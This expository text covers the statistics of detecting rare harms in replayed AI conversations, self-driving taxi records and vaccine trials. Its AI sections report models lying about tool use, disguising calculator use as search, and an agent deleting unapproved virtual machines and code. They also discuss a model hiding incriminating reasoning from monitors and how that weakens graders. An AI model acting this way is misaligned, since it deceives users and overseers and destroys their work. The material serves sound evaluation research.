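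After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 of its real conversations for misbehaviour that none of the 20 categories covered. They worked out how common a new kind would have to be for this search to find it reliably. They assumed that the search finds any kind that occurs at least 10 times, and that there are at most 10 new kinds. They allowed a 5% chance of missing any kind above the threshold, which leaves 0.5% for each of the ten. The detectable rate θ is then the smallest one for which

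P(Binomial(700,000, θ) < 10) ≤ 0.05/10.

The expected number of occurrences must be about 20, so θ is 20/700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000. The table starts from the rule of three and shows how much each requirement contributes.

| Requirement | Expected occurrences needed | Detectable rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 occurrence, 1 new kind (rule of three) | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 1 occurrence, 10 new kinds | 5.3 | 0.76 |
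| 10 occurrences, 1 new kind | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 occurrences, 10 new kinds | 20.0 | 2.9 |

Requiring ten occurrences raises the detectable rate substantially, but it allows for an imperfect search. An auditor who recognises each occurrence only 30% of the time still has a 97% chance of noticing at least one of ten. Allowing for more kinds raises the detectable rate much less, because the chance of fewer than ten occurrences falls steeply as the expected number rises. With 100 possible kinds instead of 10, the detectable rate would rise to only 3.4 per 100,000.

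The search found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. But this threshold applies to a search after release, when users have already encountered the harm. Williams and colleagues had about 200,000 conversations from each earlier model. Under the same requirements, a replay of that size has a threshold of 10 per 100,000, which equals the server agent's catastrophe rate.

The study found only one new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT traffic it examined. This was *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The behaviour began with GPT-5.1, and the study found that an automated audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have revealed it before release. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

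### Detecting a change in a known category

The rate of replies that praised or assisted extremism rose from 0.8 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. With one-sided 5% false alarms and 80% power, the earlier formula for two arms gives

n = 6.18 × (0.8 + 4.6) × 10⁻⁵ / (3.8 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 231,000 conversations per model.

A perfect simulation with 200,000 conversations per model would have had about 75% power to detect this nearly sixfold rise. For a harm 100 times rarer, detecting a rise of the same proportion would take 23 million conversations per model.

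An overseer who watches many categories will also see some changes due to chance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 in each category, using Fisher's exact test with a two-sided false-alarm rate of 10% and no correction for the number of tests. If none of 20 independent categories had changed, such tests would still report up to two changes on average, and the chance of at least one would be up to 88%.

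The changes that passed the test included a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and a fall of about 30% in false claims to have completed a task. The simplest correction for running many tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 20 categories, each test is allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, which raises the number of conversations needed by a factor of about 2.2. The extremism comparison would then need 498,000 conversations per model. Leaving out the correction is defensible if the developers only want to know which categories to investigate further, since a false alarm then matters less than a missed harm.

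### How good the forecasts were

The table gives five of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
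| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The first two forecasts correctly predicted large changes. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, and assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate.

OpenAI's older tests use prompts chosen for their difficulty. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with simulation on nine categories of disallowed content over three changes of model, for 27 changes in all. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Over all 27 changes, simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16.

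In five of only thirteen cases, simulation was right and the difficult prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the methods were equally good and the cases independent, the chance of simulation being the correct one in all five would be 1 in 32. Three of the five cases concerned extremism, where the difficult prompts had produced no unsafe replies from any model and so predicted no change.

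A forecast can also get the direction right by luck. If each simulation had about 200,000 replies, the forecast rise in extremism from 0.8 to 1.3 corresponds to about one case in one simulation and two in the other.

The main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than GPT-5.2's real rates did. For a forecast p and K cases among N real replies, the score was

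−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

which is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. Simulation had the lower score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, with a p-value of 0.66. It therefore showed no overall gain over assuming that nothing would change.

Simulation did better than the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). However, Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the competing forecasts after seeing the outcomes. In the blind comparison, before the correction, simulation had done better in eight of nine categories (p = 0.006).

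This score gives little weight to rare harms. The forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5 for extremism and 2.5 for false facts, but the error for false facts added about 40 times as much to the average score because false facts are much more common. A method could therefore get the best score while forecasting the rarest harms badly. For the larger changes, which matter most to a release decision, OpenAI reports that simulation estimated rates better than either alternative.

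### Errors that more conversations don't remove

Sample size calculations account only for error due to chance. A simulation can also be *biased*, meaning that its rate would differ from the real one even with unlimited conversations. For calculator hacking, for example, 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the true rate, but the forecast corresponds to about three. Chance can't explain a gap that large, and two million replies from the same simulation would have led to much the same forecast.

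Bias in the simulation can remove a test's power. Suppose a deployed model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies and a candidate misbehaves in 15. If the simulation reproduces only two thirds of the candidate's misbehaviour, the two models look identical, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has 5% power at any sample size. Bias in the other direction causes false alarms. If both models have a true rate of 10 per 100,000 but the simulation shows 15 for the candidate, the test raises an alarm 41% of the time with 200,000 conversations per model and more than 99% of the time with two million. A larger sample makes false alarms more likely because it shrinks the standard error but not the bias.

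An overseer can allow for bias by raising the alarm threshold. OpenAI reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 and the largest errors were roughly ten times as large. Part of the median error is sampling noise, so the first column of figures below is somewhat pessimistic for typical categories. The table assumes unlimited conversations, a known rate for the deployed model, a 5% false-alarm rate, and biases that follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale.

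| Candidate's true rate, relative to the deployed model's | Power if the median bias is a factor of 1.5 | Power if the median bias is a factor of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 17% | 44% |
| 2 times | 31% | 82% |
| 3 times | 57% | 99% |
| 10 times | 99% | practically 100% |

A more realistic simulation can improve these figures, but more conversations can't. Even the last row may be too optimistic, because an error by a factor of 21 would be about five standard deviations from zero under the assumed distribution. Real biases must therefore include more extreme cases than that distribution allows for.

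To measure the mismatch between simulation and real use, Williams and colleagues simulated already deployed models on those models' own conversations. The model and the users' messages are the same in the simulation and in real use, so any difference beyond sampling noise comes from the simulation. This mismatch accounted for much of the error for GPT-5.4 and was the main source of error in the categories with the largest errors. The researchers suspect that the main cause was generating replies with different software than the software that serves real users, a problem they say they have since fixed.

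Real rates also drift while a model is in use. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next. In the quarter of categories with the largest variation, the change between models was larger. Some of the weekly variation comes from OpenAI's updates, such as changes to the standing instructions. Drift limits accuracy even if the simulation is perfect, because one month's conversations can't determine the next month's rate. Replaying the most recent conversations may reduce the error.

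For GPT-5.6 Sol, the developers compared simulated rates for both models rather than using GPT-5.5's real rates. Any mismatch between simulated and real rates cancels out of the ratio if it multiplies both models' rates by the same factor, but not if it affects a behaviour that only one of them shows, such as a new way of misusing a tool.

OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and compared the errors with the range that sampling noise alone would produce 90% of the time. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content, where most errors were consistent with noise, and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, where several were too large to attribute to noise. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

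### When the grader makes mistakes

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of replies, so a language model grades them and the counts depend on its grades. If the grader flags a share s of real harms and wrongly flags a share f of harmless replies, then for a harm with rate p, the rate of flags is about sp + f. Suppose a harm occurs once in 100,000 replies, and the grader flags every real case but also one harmless reply in 10,000. About ten of every eleven flags are then false.

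False flags add noise to both arms, and missed harms shrink the difference between them. The two-arm formula becomes

n = (z_a + z_b)² [s(p0 + p1) + 2f] / [s(p1 − p0)]².

Comparing the server agent with its baseline requires 84,000 tickets per arm if the grader is perfect. If the grader flags every catastrophe but also wrongly flags one harmless ticket in 10,000, the comparison requires 237,000 per arm, and at one in 1,000 it requires 1.6 million. If the grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 and also misses a fifth of the catastrophes, it requires 343,000.

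The formula assumes that the grader makes mistakes equally often on both models. If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the baseline's tickets and 2 in 10,000 of the agent's, perhaps because the agent describes its work in an unusual way, these errors alone create a larger gap than the real one. People can find false flags by checking a sample of them. Finding missed harms is much harder, because they are scattered among the unflagged replies.

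OpenAI cautions that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours and that its grader for fabricated facts is known to have lower precision. For misaligned behaviour, the graders also rely on the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, because a reply can look honest even when the reasoning shows that it is deliberately false. If a new model's reasoning reveals less, its flag rate can fall even though its behaviour has not changed.

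This makes a favourable result for GPT-6 Astra harder to interpret. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff and found about 53% fewer serious flags for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If both models behaved equally badly, a grader that caught Astra's violations half as often as Sol's would produce almost the same drop. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the findings on evasion come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. Astra also did better in several tests that score its actions, so weaker detection probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

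### Replaying the work of coding agents

A coding agent reads files, runs commands and contacts other computers, so replaying its work requires an environment that responds. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to simulate the responses to the agent's commands. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, when it ran on GPT-5.4. The replays simulated a switch to GPT-5.5.

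The model that simulated the responses could consult the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of real commands and responses, and read-only connections to network services. To test the simulation's realism, a third model tried to pick out the real continuation of a task from a pair in which the other was simulated. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when it used all of them. Guessing would give 50%.

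A rate near 50% shows that ordinary tasks look right, but it is weak evidence about rare ones. If the simulation were perfect on 999 tasks in 1,000 and obviously fake on the last, the expected rate would still be 49.95%, and that last task may be the one that matters. For example, in a replay of the PocketOS task, the simulator would have had to let a token created for web domains also delete storage. If it had simulated a refusal instead, the database would have survived in the replay.

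When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its rates of misaligned behaviour roughly matched those in real use. GPT-5.5 had higher rates in most categories. For the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated continuations fooled the judge 42% of the time, though the judge was now GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation found more severity level 3 behaviour with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines this level as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of real internal use found an increase of similar size.

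OpenAI describes a real case in which a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and force-deleted working copies of code. Work on one machine may have been lost for good. Level 4, the highest, is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI hasn't observed GPT-5.6 Sol taking any such actions, which gives only an upper bound on their rate.

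Agent simulations also have smaller samples than chat simulations. With 54,000 independent tasks per model, a comparison has 80% power to detect a halved flag rate only if the safer model is flagged on at least 1 task in 2,900. Running both models on the same tasks could lower this threshold to about 1 in 8,700 at best. A harm at the server agent's rate of 1 in 10,000 would still be too rare to meet it.

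### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside evaluators can't see OpenAI's user data, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Their paper, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, compares the resulting forecasts with real rates. In a sample of this size, a behaviour needs a true rate of about 3 per 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

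For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat also identified which of two models would do better in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Grading without the chain of thought, as an outside evaluator would have to, increased the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 in a slightly larger set of models. But it roughly tripled the error for replies that conceal uncertainty.

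The data are a poor substitute for studying agents. In the six categories most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, instead generates long conversations designed to provoke serious misconduct. Both methods covered 11 of the models, and they ordered 53 of the 55 pairs the same way. This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also give a more cautious explanation, that common faults such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals largely determine both rankings. In that case, the agreement between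 the rankings is little evidence about rare, serious harm.

The paper acknowledges that the grader, an OpenAI model, may have favoured other OpenAI models. Using a different grader reversed only 5 of 105 pairs, but that grader also came from OpenAI, so this check would have missed a preference shared by both.

### Beyond one reply and one million conversations

Replaying a single reply misses most harms that unfold over time. OpenAI says that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve its estimates in preliminary experiments. But those estimates concerned faults that a grader can recognise in a reply, so the result may not apply to damage that builds up over a long task.

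Each replay starts from a situation that the predecessor helped create, so the comparison can't show the effects of the new model's own earlier work, such as months of skipped backups. Users may also give a more capable model tasks that don't appear in old conversations.

OpenAI says the method can detect behaviours that occur at least once in about 200,000 messages, and recommends adversarial tests for anything rarer. Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has a 90% chance of containing no such failure. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would require about 30 million conversations, and their search for new kinds of misbehaviour would require 200 million.

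One suggestion is to oversample risky conversations and correct for it afterwards, but this can't help detect a failure that depends on a new tool or ability if no old conversation leads the model to use it.

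## Road data comparing self-driving cars with human drivers

Self-driving taxis provide the largest public comparison between a deployed AI system and people. Researchers count miles instead of tasks and take the human baseline from police records and traffic surveys. The harms are real rather than simulated, but the comparison still depends on how they are recorded for the taxis and for human drivers.

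### The RAND calculation

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND, calculates how many miles self-driving cars would need to drive to demonstrate their safety. At the time, they had driven only about a million. The report uses the 2013 US rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles as benchmarks to answer three questions.

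1. How many miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that the death rate is no higher than the human one? By the rule of three, the answer is 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles.
2. How many miles would it take to estimate the death rate to within 20%, using a 95% confidence interval? The relative margin of error for x deaths is 1.96/√x, so the estimate needs (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles.
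3. How many miles would show that the cars' death rate is lower, if it is in fact 20% lower? For a human rate H and a rate λ for the cars, the formula is n = λ(z_a + z_b)²/(H − λ)². With a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5%, the answer is 5 billion miles for 50% power and 11 billion for 80%.

| Miles needed | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No events, 95% confidence | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
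| Estimate within 20%, 95% confidence | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement, 5% false alarms, 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5, 400 and 500 years to cover the three distances given for deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They considered even these figures optimistic, because the formula treats the human death rate as known and fixed, whereas it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

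Larger improvements take fewer miles to detect, but the formula becomes unreliable when it predicts very few deaths. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two car industry models for using a normal distribution at low counts. For cars with a death rate 80% lower than that of human drivers, RAND's formula gives 177 million miles. Cars with the human death rate would have a 14% chance of causing no deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would not be statistically significant at the 5% level. An exact test needs about 578 million miles.

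### Waymo's record by severity

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is almost as far as the first of RAND's figures. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers the first 50 million miles, up to December 2024. The table combines Waymo's data with the study's.

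| Outcome | Source and miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash worth reporting to police | IIHS, 50 million | 203 | 64 | 68% (60% to 75%) |
| Any injury, not fatal | IIHS, 50 million | 74 | 14 | 81% (68% to 89%) |
| Any reported injury | Waymo, 271 million | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo, 271 million | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
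| Serious injury or death | Waymo, 271 million | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Death | IIHS, 50 million | 1.1 | 0 | Unknown: up to 3.3 times the human rate |

The counts for the 271 million miles are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals around these counts reflect chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as known. Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers are 3.77 injury crashes, 1.61 airbag crashes and 0.21 serious crashes per million miles.

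The largest reduction, for serious injuries, is based on only three crashes. Waymo takes this category from police reports, which it has to request, and marks a case as unknown if the report hasn't arrived. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 90%. Earlier estimates used less data. A peer-reviewed paper by the company's researchers found 85% fewer serious crashes over 56.7 million miles, a result that Waymo (2025) described as statistically significant but based on few events. Waymo (2026) put the reduction at 94% after 220 million miles.

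A 100% reduction in serious crashes can rest on very little evidence. Self-driving cars had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. At the human rate, the expected number was about ten in Los Angeles but only about two in Atlanta, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none in Atlanta.

### What the mileage shows about deaths

Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, whereas RAND's counts people killed, so the two aren't interchangeable. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. This estimate is rough because Waymo divides its miles between cities differently and now also drives in Atlanta.

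The next table gives the power of a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate at the current mileage, for three possible true reductions.

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Power if 20% lower | If 50% lower | If 80% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| Airbag deployed | 437 | over 99% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
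| Serious injury or death | 58 | 46% | over 99% | practically 100% |
| Fatal crash | 6 | 5% | 20% | 66% |

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to test fatal crashes separately and reports them only within the broader categories. Its mileage is indeed too low by the usual standard of 80% power. Detecting an 80% reduction in fatal crashes would take about 286 million miles, which Waymo should soon reach. Detecting a 50% reduction would take about 880 million miles, and a 20% reduction more than 5 billion.

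What the existing record shows depends on the exact number of fatal crashes:

| Fatal crashes involving a Waymo | Chance of so few at the human rate | 95% upper limit, relative to the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 1.05 |
| 3 | 15% | 1.30 |

At least one fatal crash has involved a Waymo. *Data*, a 2026 newspaper article on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. His was the only death in reports on Waymo from June 2025 to May 2026. The IIHS study found none through 2024, but neither source covers the first five months of 2025. If this was the only fatal crash, the evidence would favour Waymo over human drivers, but a second would make it inconclusive, even if other drivers caused both.

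### Which crashes count

Operators of self-driving cars must report far more minor crashes than human drivers do. Until June 2025, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, required them to report any physical contact, while human drivers usually call the police only after noticeable damage or injury. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted "maybe" as yes.

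The result depends on this judgement. The study includes 372 driverless Waymo crashes, of which 25 were clearly worth reporting and 39 were doubtful. Counting all 372 would make Waymo's rate 83% higher than the human rate. Counting only the clear and doubtful cases makes it 68% lower, and counting only the clear cases makes it 88% lower. Across all companies, police were involved in 68% of the clear cases, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest, which gives the coding some outside support.

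Waymo instead raises the human injury crash rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The company acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit its cities and that it can't easily calculate the estimate's margin of error. It doesn't correct the rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, although some of those probably go unreported too.

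The rates for Waymo and human drivers must also use the same unit. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo's rate is based on the number of its vehicles that crash, so the human rate must be based on vehicles too. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it should.

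### Which roads and drivers count

Both studies leave out freeways. IIHS compares Waymo with human drivers on all other roads in the same urban areas, whereas Waymo's study also gives more weight to the parts of each county where its taxis drive most. This weighting raises Waymo's human benchmark because busy city streets have more crashes. Waymo's human injury rate for San Francisco is 6.71 crashes per million miles, while the IIHS rate for the wider urban area is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of this fivefold gap.

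Waymo's crash rate is lower than the human rate even in a comparison deliberately made harsh on Waymo. Its broad count of alleged injuries comes to 0.67 crashes per million miles, 55% below the overall human rate of 1.49 from IIHS. The narrow statistical interval greatly understates the uncertainty about the size of the reduction because it doesn't account for the choice of benchmark.

Matching the Waymo and human data by location leaves other differences between them. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Its cities get little snow, so neither dataset covers driving in snow. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars are also restricted to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results therefore can't be generalized to rural roads or to another company's cars.

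People also disagree about which drivers should be the standard. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) objects that the industry generally uses average human driving, which includes drunk and dangerous drivers, instead of comparable drivers or vehicles. Waymo replies that comparing with the average shows how its service changes current road safety, and that nobody records the mileage of sober, attentive drivers separately. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate but add that beating the average doesn't by itself make a car safe.

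Insurance data partly address the objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of newer vehicles with modern safety features. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, but the newer-vehicle group can still include drunk drivers.

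The choice of benchmark matters more for deaths. Kalra and Paddock cite a figure of 41% for fatal crashes that involve alcohol. Removing these crashes from the benchmark, and ignoring the small mileage of drunk drivers, would lower the expected number of fatal crashes over Waymo's miles from about six to 3.5. A fleet with that rate would have a 13% chance of at most one fatal crash, so even with only one, Waymo's record could no longer show an improvement.

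Another dispute is about empty taxis, which have no passengers to injure. About half of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty vehicle. Of those crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes involving occupied vehicles. If empty taxis had been in injury crashes as often as occupied ones, the 81% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 74%. Waymo points out that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that crashes in which an airbag deploys, which are counted whether or not the taxi has passengers, have fallen by a similar amount.

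### When the software changes

Waymo's 271 million miles cover many versions of its software and several generations of hardware. Strictly, each new version needs its own safety record, as Littlewood and Strigini argued for critical software. Waymo defends pooling the miles by arguing that studies of car safety features commonly pool versions and even manufacturers, that most of its miles are recent, and that splitting them would reduce statistical power. It uses other methods, including simulation and a written safety case, to decide whether to release a version, then uses road data to check that process.

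Pooling data across versions can show whether the service as a whole has been safer than human drivers, but it can also hide a bad update. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so a version in use for one quarter would have about 11 serious crashes at the human rate but fewer than one at Waymo's average rate. Three months of data are therefore enough to detect a version that is as dangerous as human drivers, but not one that is twice as dangerous as its predecessor.

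By the earlier formula, detecting a doubling in the rate of serious crashes would take about 1.7 billion miles per version, or eight years at the current pace. For crashes with any injury, it would take about 27 million miles, or seven weeks. Catching a bad update quickly therefore requires relying on the more frequent, less serious crashes.

### Whether minor crashes predict severe ones

Waymo has long used the number of minor crashes as, in effect, a surrogate outcome for serious injuries and deaths. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that 6.1 million miles with trained operators were enough to detect moderate to large differences in low-severity events, which the company used to track improvement.

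Waymo's later record allows a partial test of whether injury crashes can be used to predict serious ones. Human drivers have about one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would include about ten serious ones, and the chance of three or fewer would be below 1%, but Waymo had three. A prediction based on injury crashes would therefore have been right that serious crashes would be less common than with human drivers, but would have overestimated their number.

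One reason is that self-driving cars have a different mix of crashes than human drivers. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark and 93% fewer involving pedestrians, but only 48% fewer that were rear-end crashes. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for people. In the IIHS study, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, so it can include every company that reports crashes. Like Waymo's researchers, it finds that intersection and single-vehicle crashes have fallen most.

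Minor crashes can also understate the danger when the mix of crashes changes. A system that eliminated scrapes and bumps but had more head-on collisions could have fewer crashes overall while deaths increased. An overseer should therefore compare crash types separately, though each comparison then has fewer events. In head-on collisions, Waymo had nine airbag crashes where the benchmark predicted 13, a difference small enough to be chance.

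The prediction remains untested for deaths. If fatal crashes fell as much as injury crashes, the expected number in Waymo's 271 million miles would be about 1.1. If they fell as much as serious crashes, it would be about 0.3. A single fatal crash is compatible with both. The record is also compatible with a new kind of fault that causes no minor crashes. If such a fault caused one fatal crash per 200 million miles on average, there would be a 26% chance that it had not caused any yet. It would add fatal crashes at only about a quarter of the human rate, so Waymo could have this fault and still be safer than human drivers overall.

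Waymo also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results show that the software can avoid familiar human mistakes, but they can't reveal mistakes that no human driver made in those crashes.

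### The Cruise collision

In October 2023, a car from Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco, was in a collision with this unfamiliar element. According to Teoh and colleagues, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of the Cruise car, which then dragged the pedestrian and probably made the injuries worse. The harm depended both on whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian and on what it did afterwards.

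*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed significantly more often than human ride-hail drivers, while Waymo's crashed less often. About 750,000 driverless miles were enough to show the difference for Cruise. Cruise also had the notorious collision, which fits the idea that minor crashes predict severe ones, but one case is weak evidence. The crash rate also could not have shown that a car might drag someone, since very few crashes leave a person where the car could drag them.

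An evaluator could easily have missed this collision or understated its severity. A count of crashes that Cruise caused might leave it out, because another driver hit the pedestrian first, and a severity score based on the speed of the first impact would miss the dragging. Waymo's current method avoids both problems by including crashes regardless of fault and recording the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence. But it would still count this collision the same as any other serious crash.

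This Cruise collision added only one crash to the total, but Teoh and colleagues write that it and an Uber test car's killing of a pedestrian in 2018 were each enough to damage public confidence and end a self-driving programme. Cruise stopped driverless operations in the same month as its collision. The IIHS researchers found 41 driverless Cruise crashes worth reporting to police, but they couldn't calculate a rate to compare with human drivers because Cruise had never published mileage as detailed as Waymo's.

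## Medical trials of rare and delayed harms

Road studies have to justify their choice of human benchmark because nobody randomly assigns trips to Waymo or a human driver. A randomised medical trial assigns patients by chance to the treatment or to a placebo, which has no active ingredient. The placebo group is the baseline, and each patient's follow-up is one episode. Randomisation makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't make rare or late harms easier to detect.

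### RotaShield before and after licensing

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants. US regulators licensed the first vaccine against it, RotaShield, on 31 August 1998. According to the CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999), 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 controls in the trials before licensing had intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into the next.

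The rate was 2.3 times as high with the vaccine, but the difference was not significant. The vaccine arm was larger, so even with a harmless vaccine, each case had a 68% chance of falling in that arm, and at least five of the six would fall there 39% of the time. No split of six cases could have been significant at the 5% level, because all six would fall in the vaccine arm 10% of the time. With arms of these sizes, the smallest significant result in an exact one-sided test is eight vaccine cases against none.

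CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* later put the extra risk at one or two cases per 10,000 infants, and the review *Rotavirus Vaccines* gives a range from 1 in 9,474 to 1 in 4,670. Suppose that intussusception normally affects 50 infants per 100,000 a year and that researchers watch each infant for 102 days, as the planners of the next vaccine's trial assumed. The early trials would then have had an expected 2.5 to 3.6 cases in the vaccine arm and 0.6 among the controls, and their power to detect the extra risk would have been between 0.2% and 1.5%. Reaching 80% power would have taken roughly 67,000 to 214,000 infants per arm.

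The five cases still led the manufacturer to list intussusception on the package insert as a possible reaction, and CDC's advisers to ask for surveillance after licensing. Doctors, manufacturers and parents can report suspected reactions to a national system called VAERS. By 7 July 1999, it had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield, 12 of them with symptoms that began within a week of a dose.

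These reports alone proved nothing. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and at the usual rate 14 to 16 infants would have fallen ill within a week of a dose by coincidence. But CDC knew that many cases never reach VAERS, so the true number could have been much higher. It turned to two other sources:

- At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, the rate in the week after a dose was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 50. Only one infant had fallen ill in that week.
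- In Minnesota, 5 of 18 infants with intussusception had received the vaccine, all within the previous two weeks. The rate in the week after a dose was close to Kaiser's.

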